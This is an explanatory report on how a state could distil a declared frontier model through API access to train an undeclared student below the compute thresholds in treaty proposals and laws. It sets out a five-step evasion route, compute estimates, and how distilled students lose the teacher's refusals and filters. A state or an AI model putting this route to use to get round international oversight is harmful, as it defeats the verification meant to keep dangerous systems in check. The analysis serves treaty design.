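# Distillation through API access and the reach of an international AI agency

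## What is derivative-model jurisdiction, and how could distillation escape it?

Derivative-model jurisdiction is authority over an AI model based on what its developer made it from, however little computing power its training took. The idea comes from proposals for an international agency that would oversee the most capable AI systems, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear material. As of December 2026, no such agency exists and no treaty provides for one. Researchers and campaigners have written draft texts, and a few laws use similar definitions.

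Distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), is a problem for all of them. A state could put many questions to a model that the agency already oversees, keep the answers, and train a separate model on them with so little compute that no rule about large training runs applies. The technique is ordinary and lawful. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of using it on Anthropic's models without permission, but also calls distillation "widely used and legitimate" and says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

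### Why the proposals count computing power

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of learned numbers. Developers produce the weights by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. They usually count these operations in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it.

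Most proposals for international agreements set a threshold for training compute and regulate the models above it, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals made since 2023. The thresholds it lists range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Proposals use compute partly because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, so a threshold works as a first filter for models that might be dangerous. Compute is also practical to monitor, because advanced chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain and inspectors can count them.

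Other measures are harder to use. Training data quality has no standard metric, and nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer to limit training by capability but settled on compute as the available proxy.

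The full draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, built around a coalition led by the United States and China, shows what declaring a model could involve. Before starting a training run above a set size, a state would report it to a technical body, along with all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would be present at the facility, and either side could withhold its written approval. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during and after training, and could order a pause if monitoring found worrying behaviour. Smaller runs would need no approval or oversight. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

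All these duties apply to a training run, defined as a process that optimises a model's parameters. Collecting a million answers from a declared model is not training, because it doesn't optimise any model. Training begins only when someone uses the answers to optimise a second model, and the duties then depend on the size of that second run.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that this ability depends on two conditions. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters of chips to train, and any model that developers can train below the threshold must remain harmless. Distillation makes the second condition harder to meet, because a small training run can draw on a large one that somebody else has already paid for. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the enforcement measures in eight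 proposals. Their tables list many ways to track chips from the factory, search for hidden data centres and rerun declared training jobs, but no way to track the answers that a declared model gives to its users.

### Fine-tuning needs the weights, distillation needs only answers

A derivative model is one made from a declared model. The two main ways to make one require the maker to obtain different things.

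In fine-tuning, a developer adjusts a model's existing weights by training them further on new material. This typically costs less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). It requires either a copy of the weights or a service through which their owner does the fine-tuning, so whoever has custody of the weights decides who can fine-tune the model. An agency could audit that custody by asking how many copies exist and who can open them. A company loses this control when it loses custody, as happens when it publishes the weights. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos noted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's family of models, on the sharing site Hugging Face.

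Distillation can work through an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends questions to a model and gets answers back. Only text passes through the API, and the weights stay on the servers of the provider, the company that runs the model. The customer trains a student model on the collected text, and the student can differ from the teacher in size and design. The student can be trained from scratch or built from an unrelated model whose weights are public, and in either case it need not contain any of the teacher's weights. An agency that tracked every copy of the teacher would not detect this. How much of the teacher's ability the student gains varies with the method and the task.

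Rules written with weights in mind leave this gap open. Scher and colleagues, for instance, worry about powerful models that already exist when their treaty takes effect, so they set the limit on further training of those models at a tenth of the limit for new ones. But the lower limit covers only training performed on the older model itself. A student model trained from scratch on the older model's answers would, on the face of the text, count as new and get the higher limit.

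### The escape in five steps

Suppose that an agency exists and that its rule is a plain compute threshold. The escape would then go like this:

1. A company trains a model above the threshold. Its government declares the model to the agency, and inspectors examine the run.
2. A state buys access to the model. It may do this openly, or through a firm whose connection to the government is not obvious.
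3. Its engineers put a large number of questions to the model, chosen for the abilities they want, and store the answers.
4. They train a student on those answers, with less compute than the threshold.
5. The state puts the student to military use and does not declare it.

Under the plain threshold, the state did not have to declare its model, because the model is below the threshold. Its failure to declare the model in the last step is a violation only if the agency also has authority over derivatives, which is why the definition of a derivative matters so much.

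The compute used to train the student also understates the total needed to produce it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility that future training will use most of its compute to run models that generate data, and only a small fraction to update the weights. When someone else owns the teacher, the data generation runs on the provider's chips as ordinary service to a customer.

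The fourth step is the most doubtful. The student has to be good enough to be useful but small enough to stay under the threshold, which is much harder when the threshold is low. Anthropic explicitly warns of the military use in the fifth step, saying that foreign laboratories could feed distilled capabilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems. Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses and supports export controls on chips, so it has reasons to present the danger as large. The reasoning about how distillation could escape jurisdiction holds even if Anthropic's accusations are false.

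Pistillo and Villalobos describe a similar manoeuvre within a single company. A developer trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and markets only a smaller model distilled from it. They call the hidden teacher "incognito" and note that the manoeuvre's success depends on whether regulators check for unreleased models. Such checks would not help against the five steps above, because the teacher there is declared and compliant.

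### Rules that make the student inherit the teacher's status

The simplest fix is to regulate the student whenever the teacher is above the threshold, regardless of the student's own compute. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend this to American and European regulators. As an alternative, they suggest lowering the threshold for distilled models by roughly the factor by which distillation reduces compute.

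Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) is an essay that proposes an international agency and a cap on training compute. Under its accounting, a student model would inherit its teacher's training compute, which would be added to the compute spent on the student itself. The customary figure includes only the compute spent on the student. If the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, a student trained with 10²⁴ FLOP from a teacher trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is at a tenth of the threshold by the customary count and about fifty times the threshold by Aguirre's. Aguirre's accounting treats a fine-tuned model the same way, adding the compute of the model it started from.

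The compute count runs back through every model whose output was used to train the next, so a student's student inherits compute as well. The count stops where a human has made "a significant change to the input". That condition is open to dispute, because a state could have its staff edit the collected answers and declare the chain broken. The rule is otherwise extremely broad, because Aguirre sets no minimum number of answers. Some text on the public web comes from AI models, so on a literal reading, a developer who trains on web text could inherit the compute of several teachers without ever using them.

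Legislators have tried narrower versions, such as the "covered model derivative" category in California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos think the bill's wording on later modifications could have included distillation. That seems doubtful, because every part of the definition they quote starts from a copy of the covered model, and a student model trained on that model's answers is not a copy.

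New York went further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and then added any model produced from such a model by "knowledge distillation", provided that its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The definition expressly included training on a larger model's output, so it would have covered distillation through an API. It had holes all the same:

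- The student had to be smaller than the teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities". A student that matched its teacher in one military speciality and was worse at everything else might have fallen outside.
- Only students of the original large model counted, so a student's student was free.
- The method had to be "supervised learning", roughly training on worked examples. Anthropic reports that laboratories also used its model to grade answers and to produce tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A lawyer could argue that those uses were something else.

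New York's governor signed the Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amendment removed the reference to distillation, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley. The new wording, published by the New York State Senate, counts the compute for the original training run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". It does not count a teacher model's compute towards the total for a distilled student. Cooley presents the change as part of bringing New York into line with California's current law, so it is weak evidence that anyone found the distillation clause unworkable. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

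*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) quotes a recital of the EU's AI Act that counts the generation of synthetic data, or machine-produced training data, towards a model's cumulative compute. This seems to include the compute used to run the teacher to get the answers. The recital does not mention the far larger amount of compute used to train the teacher, and Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that the Act does not address the reuse of models.

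### Who holds the usage records

An inheritance rule is little use unless someone can show that a particular student model was trained on a particular teacher's outputs. The most direct evidence would be the provider's usage records, which show what each account asked, when, and who paid. Who has those records depends on where the outputs came from.

A state that uses a foreign teacher draws on a model run by a company in another country. The records are then out of the suspect's reach, and the provider has a commercial motive to examine them. Anthropic says it traced the three campaigns it reported through network addresses and the data attached to each request, among other signs. The records may still be incomplete, because some of the traffic came through resellers and other companies' cloud platforms, where the provider's listed customer is not the one who ultimately receives the answers.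 The provider is also an interested party, and its records are governed by the law of what may be a rival state. An agency would need that state's consent to see them, and the accused government would have strong reasons to dispute them.

The agency is in a much worse position when the teacher is domestic, meaning that the state draws on its own declared model. The provider answers to the government under suspicion, which could order it to withhold the logs or to keep none. The government might not even need an account if it can run a copy of the weights on its own machines. Monitoring chips would help only a little. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to distinguish chips running existing models from chips training new ones, but running a declared model is permitted, and a declared model producing training data would probably look much like one serving customers.

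Finally, a state could train on outputs that other people have already published, either as collections of model answers or as AI-written text scattered over the web. The state never deals with the provider, so the provider's logs would identify at most the original customer, who may have had a different purpose years earlier. A site that hosts a collection might have a record of who downloaded it, but not of who received a copy afterwards. Even the state's own engineers may be unable to tell which model wrote a given passage, because text copied from page to page is seldom labeled with its source.

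## How does a student learn from answers alone, and how much does it gain?

A student learns by adjusting its weights until it gives a high probability to the text its teacher produced. The gain can be large. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a public model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 samples, most of them generated by the company's own much larger reasoning models. The student solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a hard American mathematics contest, against 79.8 per cent for DeepSeek's best model. But DeepSeek could read everything its teacher generated, which an API customer usually cannot.

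### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They were working on image and speech recognition at Google and wanted to transfer what a large, slow model had learned to one cheap enough to serve many users. They thought of a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. People tend to identify that knowledge with the model's weights, they wrote, which makes it hard to see how a model with a different structure could hold the same knowledge. If knowledge is a mapping, anyone who can observe enough inputs and outputs can teach it to another model.

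The outputs they used contained more information than a plain answer. A human-written label for a picture of a BMW contains only the word "BMW", but an image recogniser gives every possible label a probability. It might give "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, and the difference shows something about how the model groups objects.

The model computes a score z for each label and converts the scores into probabilities:

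qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here qᵢ is the probability of label i, and T is the "temperature", which is normally 1. Raising T evens out the probabilities. Suppose three labels have scores of 10, 5 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 99.3 per cent, 0.7 per cent and less than 0.01 per cent, so the last two barely affect training. At T = 5 they are 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

Hinton and colleagues ran the teacher on a set of inputs at a high temperature and recorded its probabilities, pᵢ. They then ran the student on the same inputs at the same temperature and adjusted its weights to reduce this loss:

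L(soft) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Where the researchers knew the correct labels, they added a second term, L(hard) = −log q(correct), computed at a temperature of 1, and minimised a weighted average:

L = (1 − λ) × T² × L(soft) + λ × L(hard)

A small λ generally worked best. The soft term is multiplied by T² because its effect on the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/T² as the temperature rises. Without this factor, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms.

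On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large teacher network made 67 errors, and a smaller student network trained in the ordinary way made 146. The student made only 74 when it also learned to match the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible digit. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the images used to train the student. It still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test, after the researchers had adjusted a single number that made it answer "3" too rarely. The teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had given the student enough information to recognise a 3.

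### When only text comes back

A language model performs the same kind of classification for each new token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It gives a probability to every possible next token. The software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A customer whose API returns only text sees the chosen tokens but not the probabilities.

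The customer can still distil the model from stored answers. It can send each prompt several times and throw out any answers it can recognise as bad. It then trains the student to predict each remaining answer, one token at a time.

For a prompt x and a stored answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is:

L(text) = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each term uses the probability the student gives to the teacher's actual next token, given the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens. Researchers call this sequence-level distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) describes it as common practice.

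Over many samples, the text loss averages out to the soft loss at a temperature of 1, because each token appears about as often as the teacher's probability for it implies. So the API customer is training toward the same target, but gets much less information from each query. Hinton and colleagues mention a handwritten 2 that a model gives a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3. Someone who could see the probabilities would learn this from one query, while someone who saw only sampled answers would have to submit the image about a million times to see "3" once.

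The disadvantage is smaller than this suggests, because a worked solution contains thousands of tokens, each of them a training target. A student can also easily train on text from a teacher of a different design, while matching the teacher's probabilities directly is awkward unless both models divide text into the same tokens.

Filtering the teacher's answers can make the student's training data more reliable than the teacher's ordinary output. DeepSeek, for example, sampled several answers to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones to train its students.

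Text-only training has another weakness, which more samples don't fully fix. During training, the student always continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including mistakes the teacher would not have made. It may have seen few examples of how to recover from them.

### The teacher as grader and task writer

Reinforcement learning deals with this by letting the student practise on its own attempts. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the version that DeepSeek used. The model being trained writes a group of answers to the same question (16 in DeepSeek's case), and each answer gets a reward r. The software then works out how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group:

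Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of four answers earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the good answers score +1 and the bad ones −1. Training then makes the good answers more likely and the bad ones less likely.

For mathematics, a simple program can assign the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one. For code, a computer can run tests. Where no such check exists, a stronger model can grade the answers. Anthropic says it found requests that had its model, Claude, grade answers against a rubric, and it attributes these requests to DeepSeek.

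Guo and colleagues explain how such grading works when a laboratory uses its own model. They gave DeepSeek-V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, a question, a reference answer and an answer to judge, and it output "correct" or "incorrect". Helpfulness has no reference answer, so they had V3 compare pairs of answers, four times per pair with the order shuffled. They kept 66,000 pairs in which one answer was clearly better and trained a separate grading model on them.

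A laboratory could do the same with a foreign teacher. It would need the API for at least 264,000 comparisons, and could then grade any number of attempts on its own machines. The provider would have no record of the later grading.

A student trained with a model grader can drift towards answers that score well without being good. Guo and colleagues saw this with their helpfulness grader, so they used it only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in their final training stage. Judging short answers against a known solution was more robust. They had no reliable grader for long writing.

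The teacher model can also write the student's training problems. Reinforcement learning needs many problems, each with a reliable check, and Anthropic says that distillers use Claude to produce tens of thousands of them. In DeepSeek's own work, for example, researchers prompted a model to write programs that generate test inputs for coding problems. They then discarded the invalid tests and kept the ones that exposed faults in wrong solutions.

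A student trained this way learns from its own attempts on problems and tests that the teacher supplied, and may never imitate a sentence that the teacher wrote.

### What DeepSeek's students gained

The most detailed public figures on distillation from a strong reasoning model come from Guo and colleagues. Their dataset had 804,745 samples averaging about 5,400 tokens, or roughly 4.3 billion tokens in all. Mathematics made up 49 per cent of the samples, code 26 per cent, general material 22 per cent, and logic and the other sciences together less than 3 per cent. An intermediate version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, wrote the reasoning samples, and much of the rest came from data prepared for V3, although the paper describes the samples as generated with R1.

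The researchers used these samples to train six public models from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. They trained the students only to predict the stored text and did no reinforcement learning afterwards, although they expected it to help considerably.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt. AIME is an American mathematics contest, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming contest problems. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of weights. GPT-4o is an OpenAI model from May 2024 that doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers.

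| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student (70) | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student (32) | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student (14) | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student (8) | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student (7) | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student (1.5) | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning only (32) | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
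| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student has about a twentieth as many weights as R1 and came within nine or ten points of it on all three tests. No student matched R1 on any of them. These early 2025 models have modest scores by the standards of late 2026, but comparing teacher and student is still informative.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

The second-to-last row of the table is a control. To test whether the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could do as well through reinforcement learning alone, Guo and colleagues trained it for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems. It solved 47.0 per cent of the AIME problems, compared with 72.6 per cent for the distilled version. They concluded that, for small models, distillation is cheaper and better than large-scale reinforcement learning.

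Javaheri and colleagues found the opposite, with reinforcement learning beating distillation in almost every case. They trained models from several families, using the same questions for both methods, and tested them on three sets of mathematics problems.

The most likely explanation is the difference in teachers. R1 has 671 billion weights. In most of the experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, the teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion, which had gone through the same kind of reinforcement learning as the students it was compared with. A teacher only somewhat better than the student can add little to what the student would gain from practice. Neither paper tested this explanation by varying the teacher's strength, and the two also used different amounts of training data.

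When Javaheri and colleagues combined the two methods, distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the best results. They tested this combination only on models with up to 3 billion weights because they lacked the computing power for larger ones. They explain the result by noting that distillation did more to raise the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in many attempts, while reinforcement learning did more to raise the chance that it succeeds on the first attempt.

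The difference comes from the loss function. L(text) becomes very large when the student gives a low probability to something the teacher wrote, so the student learns to spread its probability over everything the teacher might do, including approaches it can't yet carry out reliably. Reinforcement learning then concentrates the probability on the approaches that work. It can only reinforce solutions that the student sometimes finds, and distillation increases the number of these.

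A serious laboratory would therefore probably use both methods. The student's final ability would then come partly from the teacher and partly from the practice that followed, and an agency couldn't tell from test scores alone how much came from each.

### Full reasoning traces and summaries

DeepSeek's students learned from complete reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that R1 writes before its final answer. The main American providers hide their models' traces and give API customers a summary along with the answer. How much this hinders distillation is disputed.

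Anthropic has tested distillation from its own model, Claude Opus 4.8. Xu Chao (许超) reports the results in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A student trained on the model's full traces scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real faults in published software. A student trained on summarised traces scored 71.8 per cent, 8.6 points lower, and so failed about 44 per cent more tasks than the first.

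These figures measure what full traces add to summaries, but not how much distillation added in total, which would require the student's score before training. Even the lower figure is high. R1 scored 49.2 per cent on the same test in early 2025, though the two laboratories may have run it differently. A student trained on summaries rather than full traces can evidently program well, however much of that ability came from Claude.

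OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the company trained students on coding and defensive security work. After some light reinforcement learning, students that had learned from exact traces outperformed those that had learned from high-level summaries.

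Javaheri and colleagues dispute how long the advantage lasts. They found that after further reinforcement learning, students without the full traces improved about as much as students that had them.

The results may be compatible. OpenAI's students had only light reinforcement learning. The students in the Javaheri study were small models solving mathematics problems, where a program can check every answer and further practice can make up for a poorer start. Repairing a large program takes many more steps, and each attempt costs more to run and check. Both companies also had a reason to emphasise the value of full traces, since they were explaining why they hide them.

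If Javaheri and colleagues are right, the main effect of hiding traces is that the distiller needs more computing power and more checkable problems of its own. The extra training counts towards a compute threshold, so hiding traces may matter to an agency even where it doesn't stop the distiller.

All of this concerns foreign teacher models. A state that runs its own declared model can record complete traces and full probabilities, so it can train a student with the richer loss that Hinton and colleagues used. People who train on published outputs get whatever someone else chose to save, which can include full traces for a model like R1, whose weights are public.

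### The base model and the choice of questions

All six of DeepSeek's students trained on the same samples, yet their AIME scores ranged from 28.9 to 72.6 per cent. Most of the difference comes from the base model, whose size and earlier training both matter a great deal. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama student in mathematics but scored lower on science questions.

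DeepSeek's failed experiments support the same conclusion. Early in the project, its researchers tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion weights, but the models' results on AIME problems did not meaningfully improve. Their answers grew longer and became repetitive. Models with 32 billion weights or more improved substantially. That size isn't a firm minimum, because a different 7-billion-weight Qwen model, specialised in mathematics, later reached 22.3 per cent on AIME through reinforcement learning, about three times the score of its standard version. The researchers chose that model because it dated from August 2024, before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, so it could not have been trained on such a model's traces from the web.

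So a state that wants a capable student needs a capable base model. Training on the samples teaches the base model to make better use of what it already contains, but it is a poor substitute for the broad training that produced the model.

The choice of questions shapes the student too. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, beat GPT-4o by 28.9 to 9.3 per cent on AIME. The claim by Guo and colleagues that this tiny model outperforms the best closed models holds only for mathematics. On the science questions, the student scored 33.8 per cent and GPT-4o scored 49.9. Its coding results were mixed, as it scored lower than GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench but had a higher rating on Codeforces, another programming contest. Nearly half the training samples were mathematics and hardly any were science, which probably explains part of this pattern. The science questions also require many facts,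 and a model that small has little room to store them.

The experiment with the missing 3s shows that a student can learn things nobody deliberately showed it. But that student saw the teacher's full probabilities, on a task with ten possible answers. An API customer sees much less of the teacher's output, and the teacher has a much wider range of abilities, so the customer will probably have to ask about whatever it wants the student to learn.

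Developers in China seem to use distillation in this selective way. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, reviews more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. It concludes that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do but can preserve chosen skills in smaller, cheaper systems. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. That is far fewer than DeepSeek's 800,000 samples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be reused many times.

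The Shanghai researchers also warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Guo and colleagues similarly say that going beyond the current frontier may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. This is a modest limitation for a state trying to escape an agency's oversight, because such a state may be content with a model somewhat worse than the declared one, as long as nobody inspects it.

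### Safeguards may not come with the answers

Anthropic said in February 2026 that models built through illicit distillation were unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, such as its refusal to help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) says more cautiously that laboratories have released distilled models without "proportionally robust safeguards". Its example is Zhipu, a Chinese laboratory that it accuses of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading American models.

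The training method makes this plausible. A student learns to refuse only if its training data contains refusals, and a distiller has little reason to keep them. Someone who filters for correct solutions will discard refusals along with wrong answers, not necessarily intending to remove a safeguard. A developer who wanted a cautious student could keep the refusals or add new ones. The student may also retain some caution from its base model.

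Providers also use safeguards that are separate from the model, such as systems that screen requests and answers, and a student trained on the answers does not acquire them. In DeepSeek's own tests, which used prompts designed to get round R1's safety training, R1 alone gave unsafe responses 85.9 per cent of the time. With DeepSeek's risk control system switched on, the figure was 4.3 per cent, mostly because the combined system rejected 87.3 per cent of the prompts. The difference would be smaller for a model with stronger safety training.

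An agency that had examined the declared teacher would therefore learn little about how the student behaves. Its tests of the teacher's abilities would roughly indicate what the student might be able to do, but its tests of what the teacher refuses to do would not show what the student would refuse.

### What this implies for narrow military tasks

None of these experiments tested a military system, though OpenAI's work on defensive security comes close. What follows is inferred from the results on mathematics, science and code.

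The main weakness of distilled models is their uneven ability. This matters less to a military buyer, who often needs one job done well, than to a company selling a general assistant. A student that is excellent at one thing and mediocre at the rest can also be small, which makes it easier to run on equipment in the field.

Distillation should work best for tasks with a quick, reliable check, because the developers can use it to filter the teacher's answers and then let the student practise. Finding and exploiting software faults is the clearest case, since developers can see whether an attack works on a test machine. It also overlaps heavily with ordinary programming and defensive security, so many of the questions would look innocent to the provider. Translating intercepted messages or sorting documents would probably transfer well too, since commercial models already do similar work for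 ordinary customers.

The ability to judge an opponent's intentions or plan a campaign is harder to distil, because no program can mark the answers and a model used as the grader would have the flaws DeepSeek found in its helpfulness grader. The student could learn to write plans that read like the teacher's, but its developers would have trouble telling whether the plans were good.

Distillation cannot supply information that the teacher never had, such as the radar signature of a particular aircraft. For tasks that depend on such information, the state would have to train the student on its own secret data, and the teacher would contribute at most general skills, such as writing signal-processing software. The claim that the finished system derives from the declared model would then be weak, even if distillation had saved its developers a good deal of work.

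## Would the student's training fall below the thresholds?

The distillation run would almost certainly fall below the thresholds. Training a model with 32 billion weights on 800,000 long answers takes about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below every numerical limit in the main treaty proposals and far below the thresholds in American and European law. But training a base model of that size from scratch takes about a thousand times as much compute, which the strictest proposal would prohibit. A state's chance of avoiding the limits therefore depends mostly on whether it can get a base model that someone else has already trained.

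### The limits in four proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten found numerical limits in four of the eight proposals they compared. They distinguish strict limits, above which an agreement would ban training, from lower limits, above which a developer would need a licence or have to accept monitoring.

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 has the lowest strict limit, 10²⁴ FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) set theirs at 10²⁵ FLOP in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Aguirre's essay and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) both propose banning training above 10²⁷ FLOP and requiring a licence above 10²⁵.

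Aguirre and Miotti also limit how fast a group of chips can calculate. Miotti requires a licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and Aguirre above 10¹⁸, with bans at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰. Nvidia's H100 chip, which researchers often use as a unit of computing power, performs up to about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so roughly 100 H100s would reach the lowest limit.

The strict limits differ by a factor of 1,000 because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues think that setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low, so they chose a figure slightly below the compute used for strong models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They also wanted a margin for better training methods, because an estimate they cite has the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falling by a factor of about three each year.

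### Small runs under the November 2025 draft

The draft's lower limits would matter most to a distiller. A state must report any run above 10²² FLOP and get approval for it. The draft separately bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP, where post-training means any training after a model's first long run on broad data. This ban is aimed at models older than the treaty. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 such models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many with public weights. They accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, and aim only to prevent large modifications.

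The draft also limits unmonitored hardware. States must use declared facilities for any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Two standard eight-chip servers in the same building are therefore exempt, but three are not. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

These limits are consistent with each other. On favourable assumptions, 16 H100s (two servers) take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues knowingly allow anyone with that much hardware to train up to the monitored limit undetected, because models trained with 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless. But that evidence comes from models whose entire training took 10²² FLOP. It doesn't show that using 10²² FLOP to improve a much larger model is harmless, and the draft leaves both kinds of training unmonitored.

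### A worked example

A common rule of thumb for the compute needed to train a language model is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

Suppose that a base model has 32 billion weights and its developer trained it on 18 trillion tokens:

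C(base) ≈ 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A state then fine-tunes this model on 800,000 answers from a declared teacher. If the answers average 10,000 tokens, the collection contains 8 billion tokens, and going through it twice makes 16 billion:

C(distillation) ≈ 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The assumed answer length is nearly twice the average in DeepSeek's dataset, so this estimate is probably high. Even so, training the base model took about 1,100 times the estimated compute.

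Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would finish the distillation run in 5.6 days, but training the base model on them would take 17 years. The chips should also have enough memory for the distillation run. Ordinary training methods need roughly 16 bytes per weight, or about 512 gigabytes here, plus some working space, and the 16 chips have 1,280 gigabytes in total.

The table compares both figures with the limits in the proposals and in current law.

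| Limit | FLOP | Base model | Distillation run |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 draft, monitoring | 10²² | 350 times the limit | 31% of the limit |
| November 2025 draft, ban on post-training | 10²³ | does not apply | 3% |
| November 2025 draft, ban on training | 10²⁴ | 3.5 times the limit | 0.3% |
| Al Ramiah, ban; Aguirre and Miotti, licence; EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 35% | 0.03% |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | 3.5% | 0.003% |
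| Aguirre and Miotti, ban | 10²⁷ | 0.35% | 0.0003% |

Two of the proposals might cover the student anyway. Aguirre would add the teacher's compute to the student's, so the figures in the table would not be the ones compared with the threshold. *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that this requirement has no FLOP threshold.

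### Adding reinforcement learning

The reinforcement learning that would probably follow distillation takes more compute. Suppose the student trains for 10,000 steps, about as many as the Qwen model in DeepSeek's control experiment, and generates 512 attempts of 10,000 tokens each at every step, or about 51 billion tokens in total. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per weight and training on it takes about six, so this training would need about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

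This is above the monitored limit in the November 2025 draft, but only 13 per cent of the limit for post-training. The state would have to report the run and show inspectors the training data. But that data would be problems and tests, because the teacher's answers were used in the earlier run, which was too small to report. The draft's limits apply to each run, and its definitions have no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Unless the technical body adopted such a rule, the state could also split this run into several of less than 10²² FLOP each.

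### Where the base model comes from

Downloading a base model is by far the easiest option. DeepSeek's students all started from public models, and copies of those will remain in circulation regardless of any future treaty. If a treaty prevented new releases, distillers would have to work with ever older models, but they could still improve them with answers from the best declared teacher.

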